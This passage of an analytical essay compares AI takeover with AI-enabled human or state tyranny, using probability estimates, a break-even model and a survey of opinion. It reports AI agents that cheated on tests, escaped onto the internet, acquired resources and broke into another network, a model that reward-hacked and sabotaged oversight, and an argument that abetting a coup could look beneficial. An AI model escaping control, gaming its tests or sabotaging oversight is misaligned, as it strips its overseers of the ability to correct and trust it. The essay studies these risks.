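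Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%. That person would have to get past a government that can see the company becoming too powerful and can stop it. Governments do have the means to stop a company, since the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models in June 2026 without a new law. It is less certain that a government would notice in time. Australian officials learned about the breach of their Medicare portal about three months after it happened, and a company head who was hiding a plan would be harder to catch than a careless one.

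The 23% covers only part of what people fear from secretive states. A security agency that escapes oversight in the way Glennon describes has hundreds of managers, so it would not count, and neither would a ruling party with a few thousand powerful members. But the figure would include a dozen people who ruled mildly.

The 23% is conditional on superintelligence arriving and people solving alignment, but these conditions don't fully explain the gap between it and the "below 1%" of 80,000 Hours. If there is an 80% chance of superintelligence this century and a 60% chance that people then solve alignment, the 23% becomes 0.23 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 11%, which is still more than ten times higher. Part of the remaining gap is due to definitions, because totalitarianism requires the complete subservience of the population. Another part is due to disagreement about resistance. 80,000 Hours assumes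 that a dictator who has the technical means to entrench himself forever, and tries to, has a 5% chance of succeeding, partly because it expects the rest of the world to fight back. This caps its total at 5%, however likely the earlier steps are. The 5% may be too low if AI can replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped rulers in the past.

Both numbers rest mostly on judgement. The essay gives wide ranges, which it describes as a mixture of gut estimates and results from a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, which has its own simulation, gives a chance of more than 50% that stable autocracy is the default result of the present course. Published guesses about the risk from states therefore differ by a factor of more than fifty.

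### A break-even calculation

The 23% is the chance of human takeover if people solve alignment, while the figures for machine takeover mostly apply if they fail. To compare them, let *a* be the chance that people solve alignment, given that superintelligence arrives this century, and let *t* be the chance that machines take over if people fail. The chance of human takeover is then 0.23*a*, and the chance of machine takeover is (1 − *a*)*t*. The chance that superintelligence arrives would multiply both, so it does not affect which is likelier.

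The two risks are equally likely when 0.23*a* = (1 − *a*)*t*, or *a* = *t* / (*t* + 0.23). If the chance of solving alignment is higher than this, human takeover is more likely. The last column leaves out the 8% for company heads acting alone, to better approximate the risk from states.

| Chance of machine takeover if alignment fails (*t*) | Break-even chance of solving alignment, all routes (23%) | Break-even chance, without company-only routes (15%) |
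|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Someone who agrees with Bensinger and colleagues would set *t* close to 1 and need to be at least 81% confident of solving alignment before worrying more about human rulers. But someone who thinks misaligned machines would usually fail to take over, or never try, could worry more about human rulers even if they thought alignment would probably fail.

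The equation can also be used to compare the two risks without separate guesses for *a* and *t*. Let *m* be the overall chance of machine takeover, given superintelligence. Machines take over only if alignment fails, so *a* cannot be more than 1 − *m*, and the chance of human takeover cannot be more than 0.23 × (1 − *m*). If *m* is above about 19%, machine takeover is therefore more likely, whatever the values of *a* and *t*. Ord explained in a 2020 interview that his 10% combined a 50% chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity with a 20% chance that people would not then remain in charge of their future. That 20% is just above the threshold, so anyone who accepts both it and the essay's 23% has to rank machine takeover as more likely.

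Carlsmith's figures point the other way. He reached 5% by multiplying six steps:

- 65% that people can build advanced, planning AI systems by 2070
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 40% that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some of the misaligned ones seek power in very damaging ways
- 40% that this grows until humanity has permanently lost power
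- 95% that such a loss is an existential catastrophe

Carlsmith's third step is close enough to failing to solve alignment for a rough comparison. It gives a value of about 0.6 for *a*, and the next two steps give about 0.65 × 0.4, or 0.26, for *t*. Machine takeover then has a chance of about 10% and human takeover about 14%. Carlsmith has since at least doubled his total, and doubling the chance of machine takeover would make it the likelier of the two. The inputs are too uncertain for a gap of four percentage points to mean much.

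Under this formula, each ten points added to *a* raises the chance of human takeover by 2.3 points and lowers the chance of machine takeover by 10*t* points. Better alignment therefore reduces the total chance of takeover only if *t* is above 0.23. If *t* is lower, better alignment would increase the total, because a few people would take over in some worlds where nobody otherwise would have.

This illustration leaves out a good deal. It treats alignment as either solved or unsolved, although a model might be reliable enough to run a tax office and still betray the leader of a coup. It counts no human takeovers where alignment fails, but a ruler might use weaker AI to entrench himself before superintelligence arrives. It also omits the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

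Some people reject the distinction between the two risks. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum discussion of power concentration, includes the objection that most takeovers would involve both people and machines seeking power, so nobody could tell at the time which kind was under way. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophy paper by Bales, similarly treats a group using AI to seize power as one of the ways AI might disempower humanity. These are good reasons not to expect a clean division, but the distinction still matters when choosing precautions. An obedient machine would not seize power for itself, but its obedience would make it possible for people to seize power with it.

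### Extinction, permanent tyranny and tyranny that ends

Historians know roughly how many people past tyrannies killed. 80,000 Hours estimates that the worst totalitarian crimes of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people, and perhaps more than 100 million. Timothy Snyder, drawing on archives that opened after the Cold War, estimated that Nazi Germany deliberately killed 11 million non-combatants and Stalin's Soviet Union 6 million, or 12 million and 9 million when foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included. Estimates of deaths in the famine that Mao's Great Leap Forward caused range from about 15 million to Frank Dikötter's 45 million or more. The Khmer Rouge killed 1.5 to 2 million people.

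Those four add up to between 34 and 68 million deaths. To pass 100 million, a writer has to add Mao's other campaigns and several more regimes, or rely on older estimates such as R. J. Rummel's figure of 62 million for the Soviet Union alone, which is far higher than the archives support. *The Black Book of Communism* (1997) gave a total of nearly 100 million for communist governments, but two of its main contributors objected to that total. Much of the dispute is about whether famine deaths count as killings. They probably should when we judge how dangerous such regimes are, because a government that jails people for reporting bad news is slow to find out that its people are starving.

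Extinction today would kill about 8 billion people, roughly 80 times the highest of these totals. A 0.38% chance of extinction, the superforecasters' figure, means about 30 million expected deaths, close to the low estimate for those four regimes. Hubinger's 10% means 800 million. Counted this way, machine takeover is the greater risk even for people who think it quite unlikely, as long as the tyranny they compare it with would eventually end.

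It is harder to judge how bad a permanent tyranny would be. 80,000 Hours think it could be as bad as extinction or worse, because millions or billions of people would suffer with very little hope of change. Others would reply that even in the cruellest states, people have mostly wanted to go on living, and their lives have included love and friendship. Which is worse depends partly on how much it matters that future generations exist. If their absence would be a great loss, extinction would destroy all of the future's value and tyranny only part of it. If it would be no loss, but the misery of people who do exist still counts, then centuries of misery could outweigh the deaths of everyone alive today.

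It also depends on how long the tyranny lasts, which nobody living under it could know. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year. Half of such regimes would fall within 69 years, and only about one in 23,000 would last a thousand. If AI lowered the yearly chance to 0.01%, nine in ten would last a thousand years. For the first few decades, the two regimes might look alike to their subjects. North Korea's government, for example, has been in the hands of one family since 1948, and it could end next year or long outlast this century.

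The break-even point depends heavily on how bad each kind of takeover would be. If human takeover is only a tenth as bad as machine takeover, the expected harms are equal when the chance of solving alignment is 0.81, 0.96 or 0.98, for the same three values of *t*. If human takeover is twice as bad, the break-even points fall to 0.18, 0.52 and 0.68. The relative severity of the two kinds of takeover therefore matters about as much as the probabilities do, and it has been studied much less.

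### Whether a human ruler would be worse than a machine

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) questions the assumption, common among people who fear machine takeover, that a human ruler, however bad, would be better. Forethought labels it a rough research note. It was written by Tom Davidson, who was also lead author on *AI-enabled coups*.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI model. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers reward AI models for being helpful and honest, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. He found the models of early 2025 humble, patient and kind, and expected later ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

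But only an unusual machine or person would take over. Davidson draws two bell curves to show why this matters, and invented numbers make them easier to follow. Suppose human values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems have better values on average, scoring 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because nobody knows quite what training will produce. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, even though AI systems as a whole score better than people.

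Davidson then gives a reason to trust this picture less. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether they respect laws and accept correction, and only partly on what they want in the long run. A machine with decent aims might take over to pursue them. A takeover would therefore show that the machine's developers had failed to make it accept correction, but would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good aims.

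People who would try to rule the world are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. A few might want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which a machine has no obvious reason to do. A human ruler might also make terrible blunders that a superintelligence would avoid, although a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too. Davidson acknowledged that a ruler with complete security and endless wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone, but on balance he leaned towards thinking that machine takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

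His main doubt was about how developers would train later models. He expected them to run out of human writing and train models mostly on tasks that a computer can score, such as programming. Such training rewards steady progress and efficient use of resources more than kindness, and a machine with those drives might fill the future with things no human would value. Participants in the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raised the same doubt. One thought his view was correct if alignment turned out to be easy, but not if developers relied heavily on rewarding results. Later evidence favours the critics. OpenAI's model that learned to cheat a flawed grader also became more likely to sabotage oversight, and the agents that broke out in 2026 make it harder to assume that models are nicer than people.

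Another participant objected that machines are much more likely to cause extinction, because almost no competent human wants it. Someone replied that nobody in history has been able to do without other people. They argued that Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed it, and that a ruler who could replace everyone with machines he liked better might kill nearly all of them. The first participant answered that, beyond food and shelter, people mostly want things from other people, even if only their fear. They also pointed out that a surviving population might one day get free, a chance that extinction would remove.

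This last argument is the hardest for Davidson to answer. A tyrant could do as much harm as a machine, but he would have to stay in power and remain cruel for a very long time, while extinction would only have to happen once. Davidson does show that a human victory is no safe fallback, because the right comparison for a rogue machine is a ruler who chose to take over the world.

A difference in severity between the two risks can lead to alarming conclusions. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant supposed that human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and machine takeover all of it. If a human takeover would prevent a machine one, and the chance of a machine one is above 10%, then making a coup more likely could look like a good thing. Others replied that a coup would not end an international race, would replace many futures in which nobody takes over, and could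 give a misaligned system an opportunity to seize control. The argument also has a practical weakness, since anyone planning a coup could use it. Davidson and his co-authors call the two risks comparable in importance, and the reasoning on either side hardly supports a more precise ranking.

### Weighing history against theory and experiment

History provides strong evidence for some of the steps that lead to permanent tyranny and none for others. It leaves no doubt that some people want total power, that they sometimes get it in large and educated countries, and that they kill on a vast scale once nobody can stop them. But no ruler so far has been able to manage without human supporters. If ten totalitarian regimes had each had a one in four chance of lasting for ever, there would still have been about a 6% chance that all ten would end. That such regimes have always ended is therefore weaker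 reassurance than it sounds, even before accounting for how AI changes the odds.

AI's effects on today's autocracies do not settle the matter either. Steve Feldstein writes in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organize and makes it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. Both sides can buy these tools, so their effects would be a poor guide to a world in which only one side had a superintelligence.

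For machines, the evidence is weaker on motives than on capabilities. Researchers can measure in an afternoon what a model can do, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests leave little doubt that models can hack. Evidence about motives has grown since last year. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back over the year since their book came out, Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026) report that the OpenAI agents that cheated on tests and reached the internet in 2026 also acquired resources, appointed leaders and systematically investigated their own mortality.

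If that account is right, the agents did some of what Omohundro predicted in 2008, though no one had programmed them to. The account comes from people who have argued for years that superintelligence will kill everyone, so they had reason to describe the events in the most striking terms. An agent trying to pass a test may also find internet access useful. Still, the behaviour fits the theory better than the Air Canada chatbot or the misplaced coin does. No incident has shown a machine that stayed out of human control after people noticed and tried to regain it.

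One way to weigh such different evidence is to compare the risks step by step rather than as totals. The motive for human takeover is well established by history, but the means are speculative. For machine takeover, the means are growing quickly and are easy to test, while the motive is disputed. Evidence about machine takeover will also arrive faster, because laboratories can test every new model for signs of power-seeking and nobody can run a similar experiment with dictatorship. Estimates of machine risk should change as those results come in, which is a reason to give Ord's 2020 figure less weight than more recent ones.

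The worst outcome of either risk requires AI far beyond today's, so sceptics who dismiss Hubinger's 10% because they think superintelligence is a fantasy must dismiss the 23% too. That leaves ordinary tyranny, which has killed tens of millions of people without intelligent machines, and for those sceptics the state is clearly the greater danger. People who expect superintelligence this century cannot settle the question from history. Their ranking depends mainly on whether they think engineers will learn to control it, and judging by what Hubinger said in September, engineers do not yet know how.

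## How writers, experts and the public have ranked the two risks

Few people have ranked uncontrollable machines directly against secretive states. Most writers have compared machines with one thing states do, such as preparing for nuclear war or watching their own citizens. Their conclusions differ partly because they had different state dangers in mind. Machines also changed so much between 2007 and 2026 that a good early reason for dismissing them could later stop applying.

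### Nuclear war and digital dictatorship, 2007 to 2018

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (2007) called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". Most of his talk considered what might follow if engineers never worked out how to write the software needed for it. He thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might then get worse, because the danger of war would remain and environmental stress could worsen it.

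Vinge worried most about a return to the Cold War's nuclear standoff. He could think of no other threat "where our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". He thought the fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget the years from 1970 to 1990, when states might have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any political leader choosing to. Nuclear planners also kept raising the level of damage they considered acceptable.

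Calling the Singularity the most likely good outcome does not quite rank the two risks, because it leaves open how likely a bad one is. Vinge himself had listed human extinction among the possible results in a 1993 essay. He also did not fear secrecy in states, since nuclear deterrence works only if the enemy knows about the weapons.

In July 2015, Edward Geist (2015) also ranked nuclear weapons first in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. TRANSCEND Media Service (2015) reprinted the review. Geist called the risks of self-improving machines "grossly exaggerated" and did not want them to distract people from existing dangers.

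Geist based his case on the history of AI. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program that repeatedly reduced the difference between the current situation and a goal. It could solve logic puzzles and prove theorems in geometry, and its makers tried to get it to improve itself. But it was bad at practical problems, because people can rarely specify those completely. By the 1970s researchers had concluded that a program's power came mostly from its stored knowledge and much less from its reasoning methods. Geist inferred that a machine could not become superintelligent simply by rewriting its reasoning methods, and he expected diminishing returns from more data and processing power.

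He thought far weaker AI could still make nuclear war more likely. A country's missile submarines deter an attack because nobody can find them, but the Pentagon was developing drones to hunt submarines. If drones could find them, a government might fear losing its submarines and be tempted to fire first.

The warning about submarines has held up better than the forecast about intelligence. Geist thought the scenario of a machine solving the problem of how proteins fold was fanciful. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It had learned from more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had worked out, so Geist was right that knowledge matters. But people have written down an enormous amount of knowledge, and engineers found they could train machines on it.

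The *Bulletin* also published the opposite view in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), a reply to Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic*. Torres accused Shermer of attacking ideas that had little to do with actual AI safety research.

By 2018 surveillance had begun to replace nuclear war as the danger from states in these comparisons. Nicholas Wright, a neurologist who studies AI and politics, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that fears of AI escaping human control and taking people's jobs had dominated the debate about it. He added a third fear, that governments would use AI to monitor and control their citizens far more closely than before. This would give authoritarian countries the first plausible alternative to liberal democracy since the end of the Cold War. Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* (2018) reported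 that he called this system "digital authoritarianism" and expected it to follow people in China from the moment they woke up.

Wright listed this danger alongside the Singularity without saying which was worse. He added it because it requires neither superintelligence nor a malfunction. The system would do what its owners wanted, and the better it worked, the more attractive it would look to other governments.

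### Writers who fear the owners more than the machines

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more writers argued that the danger came from the people who would own and use AI. In *Creeping Toward Dystopia* (2023), the economic historian Robert Skidelsky wrote that the real danger was that governments and companies would use AI to undermine human autonomy, not that AI would become autonomous.

Skidelsky argued that how far a government spies on its citizens depends on its political system as well as its technology. China's rulers faced few checks and had built the world's most pervasive surveillance system. He feared that Western countries would follow, because governments tend to put national security above civil liberties when international tension rises. As evidence, he cited the European Union's draft AI Act, which restricted practices such as predictive policing but exempted national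 security and defence. The final law of 2024 supports his argument, since it does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for those purposes.

His reason for discounting the risk from machines has held up less well. He wrote that nobody had yet built a machine with the self-awareness and ability to make informed decisions that most people associate with intelligence. The agents that OpenAI lost track of in 2026 did not need self-awareness to break into another company's network.

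Mises Wire's *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, an essay from a libertarian institute, criticizes AI researchers for discussing what "we" should do about "bad actors" while overlooking the one "with the worst record of all: the state". The state claims a monopoly of legitimate force, paid for much of the early research on neural networks, and now buys AI for its intelligence agencies. The essay also expresses hope that AI will strengthen citizens by helping them read laws and check government spending.

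Historians would agree about the record, but it can't be used to judge whether a new danger is greater than an old one. The essay's point about the word "we" is more persuasive, because people who call for society to control AI often mean that a government should.

The literary scholar James O'Sullivan mainly criticizes private companies in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which the magazine Noema published in December 2025. He observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it. He argues that by describing a danger that only experts can handle, they make themselves look indispensable and ordinary regulation look trivial. In his view, the question is who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence people build.

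O'Sullivan is probably right that such warnings can be good for business, but that doesn't make them false. His theory also doesn't explain why some people give them. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, and Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the whole industry. Krasodomski (2026) takes a more balanced view in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House. He thinks people should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

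Thirteen days after Coxon's resignation, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) explained in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* why he feared other people more than AI. He argued that any machine powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. If one did attack, people could fight back with equally powerful AI systems on their side. He thought it much more likely that humans would train AI and send it on destructive missions.

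Omohundro's chess robot is an answer to Franzen's first argument. More intelligence would make the robot better at achieving its goal, but would give it no reason to change that goal. Franzen's second argument is stronger, because other systems might well outnumber a single rogue one. But it depends on engineers having aligned the defending systems, which might share the attacker's faults if developers had trained them all the same way.

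Writers who put the danger from humans first can propose opposite remedies. O'Sullivan wants communities and public bodies to have more say over what companies build. The Mises Wire essay argues for giving the state less power over AI, and Franzen favours cooperation among companies and governments.

### Those who fear both, or put machines first

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio avoided choosing whether machines or their users posed the greater risk. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, defined "rogue AIs" as dangerous and powerful systems that would pursue harmful goals whether or not any human intended the result. This definition covers both a machine that has escaped human control and one that a dictator has deployed.

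This makes sense for someone planning a defence, because the victims of an attack may not know at first whether anybody ordered it. Bengio proposed that an international network of laboratories develop safe AI that could defend against rogue systems. Spreading the work among countries would also make it harder for one government to take over. But his definition doesn't help decide which danger deserves more money, and defenders would eventually need to know whether there was a human enemy to arrest or negotiate with.

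Bengio also acknowledged that companies have commercial interests in the debate, and added that researchers like himself find it psychologically hard to accept that work they thought would help humanity might do severe harm. O'Sullivan suspects that insiders exaggerate the danger, but they also have reasons to play it down.

Miles Taylor entered government because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. He became chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security in Trump's first term and later worked on security strategy at Google. In *AI and the Collapse of State Power*, a May 2026 interview on the Hidden Forces podcast, he said that the attacks had threatened a nation whereas AI threatens the species, a difference he called "an order of magnitude".

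Taylor first worried about AI because it might help someone design a pandemic. He now also doubts that people can keep control of machines smarter than themselves, and compares trying to do so to stopping water from flowing through rocks. One reason he gives is that companies cannot keep their secrets. He points to reports that source code for Anthropic's Claude had leaked, and fears that attackers could build on it and remove its protections. This example is weaker than he suggests, because source code is little use for copying a model without the trained parameters.

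His ranking compares AI with terrorism and leaves out the danger from security agencies themselves. Taylor has more reason than most former officials to think about that danger, because Trump ordered an investigation of him in 2025, years after he had criticized Trump anonymously in *The New York Times*. In the interview, however, his concern about the agencies was their ignorance. He called the government's understanding of advanced AI "pathetic" and blamed pay, since a fairly senior civil servant might earn $150,000 and an AI engineer several times that. He also said that officials who spend all day reading classified reports come to overestimate what they know.

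If Taylor is right, agencies may be poor at controlling dangerous machines but still good enough at using ordinary ones for surveillance, because reading a country's messages with an AI model takes much less expertise than judging whether the next model is safe.

### A warning from a one-party state

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The article warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version published on the journal's website eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), kept the warning.

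The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) had reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. But according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are talking openly about machines that improve themselves, and one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

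Qing Yuan names other dangers, including forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a war. The list does not include governments using AI to watch their own citizens. This omission is hardly surprising in a party journal, since a one-party state has an obvious interest in warning about machines rather than about itself, but it limits what the essay can contribute to the comparison.

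The essay also served a diplomatic purpose. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and it blames unnamed countries for using export controls to split the world's AI industry and for forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Still, the warning about machines is probably sincere. The party depends on controlling what people read and how they organize, so it would lose more than most governments if it could not control its own software. The essay is some evidence against the view, held by some Americans, that China would never accept limits on AI, but China has not yet backed it with action.

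In China, keeping AI under control also means keeping it from threatening the Party's rule. Skidelsky noted in 2023 that the whole Chinese regulatory system was designed to preserve political stability, so a machine could count as controlled there and still help the Party repress people.

### Where the disagreement lies

These writers might disagree about facts, predictions or values, and each kind of disagreement calls for a different remedy. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which kind it was, using interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, where many AI researchers and executives have spoken at length. They first released the study in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

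The researchers used AI models because there were too many arguments to compare by hand. Two models independently summarized each guest's views on AI and broke them into conclusions and premises, including premises the guest left unstated. A third model checked both versions against the interview and settled the differences. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

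On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker to find where the arguments first diverged. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in these arguments and how often it was the root of a disagreement.

| Kind of premise | Example from a guest | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
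|---|---|---|---|
| Present or past fact | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Cause and effect | Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Definition | Permanent control of superintelligence is like a perpetual motion machine | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Value judgement | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |

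About two thirds of the root disagreements were about forecasts or causes, although less than 40% of the premises were. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether machines will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

In the catalogue of arguments, eight speakers argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so any danger to civilization comes from people misusing them. The researchers counted this as an optimistic view of existential risk. Seven speakers argued that a few companies or states would use powerful AI to monitor and control whole populations, perhaps permanently, which the researchers counted as pessimistic.

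Skeptics and pessimists about machine risk both fear people who misuse AI. Skeptics fear those people instead of the machines, while most pessimists fear both. Franzen and Skidelsky belong mainly with the skeptics and Bengio with the pessimists. Someone who says "I worry more about the people" may therefore think that machines are harmless, or that they are dangerous both on their own and when people misuse them. A survey that only lets respondents choose between the two risks would miss this difference.

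The study's counts do not show how common each view is among experts, because one host chose the guests and many of them work in technology. Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said in public, which may differ from what persuaded them. Values might also matter more in a disagreement between *Qiushi* and Mises Wire than in one between two guests on an American podcast. But if the main finding is right, new evidence about machines should change some minds, at least among listeners who have not yet taken a side.

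### What surveys of researchers and the public have found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, covered both risks. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations came next at 73%, level with dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals was not among the top five.

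The same researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The two results are compatible because people asked about "concern" can weigh likelihood and severity however they like, and someone may reasonably feel more concern about a harm that is already happening than about a 5% chance of a much worse one. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and they answered long before the incidents of 2026. The survey is good evidence that experts once ranked digital dictatorship high, but poor evidence of what they think now.

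Americans have feared their government for longer than they have feared AI. The annual Chapman Survey of American Fears asks people how afraid they are of each danger on a long list. In 2015, two years after Snowden's disclosures, the most common fear was corrupt officials, with 58% afraid or very afraid. The top ten also included companies tracking personal information, feared by about 45%, and the government doing so, feared by 41%. Corrupt officials still came first in 2025, at 69%. No fear of intelligent machines made the top ten in either year.

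Corruption is different from secret power, though, and people who fear a bribed official may be quite happy with the NSA. Even soon after a scandal about government spying, more people feared tracking by companies than by the government. Carr had raised the same worry about companies in his reply to Dyson.

Fear of AI rose quickly in September 2026. In a poll of about 2,300 people by Blue Rose Research, which Franzen cites, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The results were dated 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation, and one journalist said they showed a year's change in attitudes in a single week. Such a rapid change may not last. Blue Rose is also aligned with the Democratic Party, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had criticized its earlier AI polls for leading questions.

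The 64% and the 69% do not show that the two fears are now about equal, because Blue Rose asked what people thought likely and Chapman asked what frightened them. A person can think a disaster likely in the distant future without being afraid of it. To rank the two fears, a pollster would have to ask the same people about both in the same words and say how severe each outcome would be.

### Whether one fear crowds out the other

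Geist thought that superintelligence distracted people from nuclear weapons. O'Sullivan thinks it distracts them from surveillance and the treatment of warehouse workers, and Carvalho wrote in 2025 that it had overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. By September 2026 think tanks had taken up the question, and Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) asked whether existential fears were overshadowing more immediate threats. Each writer names a different neglected danger, usually the one he considers most serious, which is reason enough to look for evidence that attention has actually shifted.

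Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it was already causing, or emphasized its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks.

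In a large experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. If reading about extinction made people less concerned about other dangers, an experiment this large should have detected it.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but O'Sullivan's version is mostly about money and legislation. Someone who says in a survey that they are very worried about two things doesn't have to choose between them, but a congressional committee with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget does. The experiment also measured the effect of a few headlines, not years of coverage, and it did not compare fear of machines with fear of secret agencies.

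O'Sullivan's evidence about policy is suggestive but thin. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, and that Britain set up a task force to study extreme risks. He does not show that either government would otherwise have done more about surveillance. The European Union's AI Act counts against his argument, because it regulates the most powerful models and also bans social scoring and restricts facial recognition by the police. The Act does exempt national security, but Skidelsky's explanation, that governments put security first, accounts for that exemption better than any preoccupation with superintelligence.

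American politics in 2026 does not fit the claim well either, because both subjects got attention that year. The House refused to extend Section 702 in June, and members of Congress had put forward three major AI bills by December, though neither subject was settled.

The alarm of September 2026 allows a proper test of the claim, because the alarm came suddenly and had little to do with surveillance law. Researchers could count the hearings, news stories and donations devoted to surveillance in the months before and after, and compare them with the same months in earlier years. A fall would support O'Sullivan if nothing else explained it. If interest in surveillance held steady or rose, that would weaken the distraction argument.
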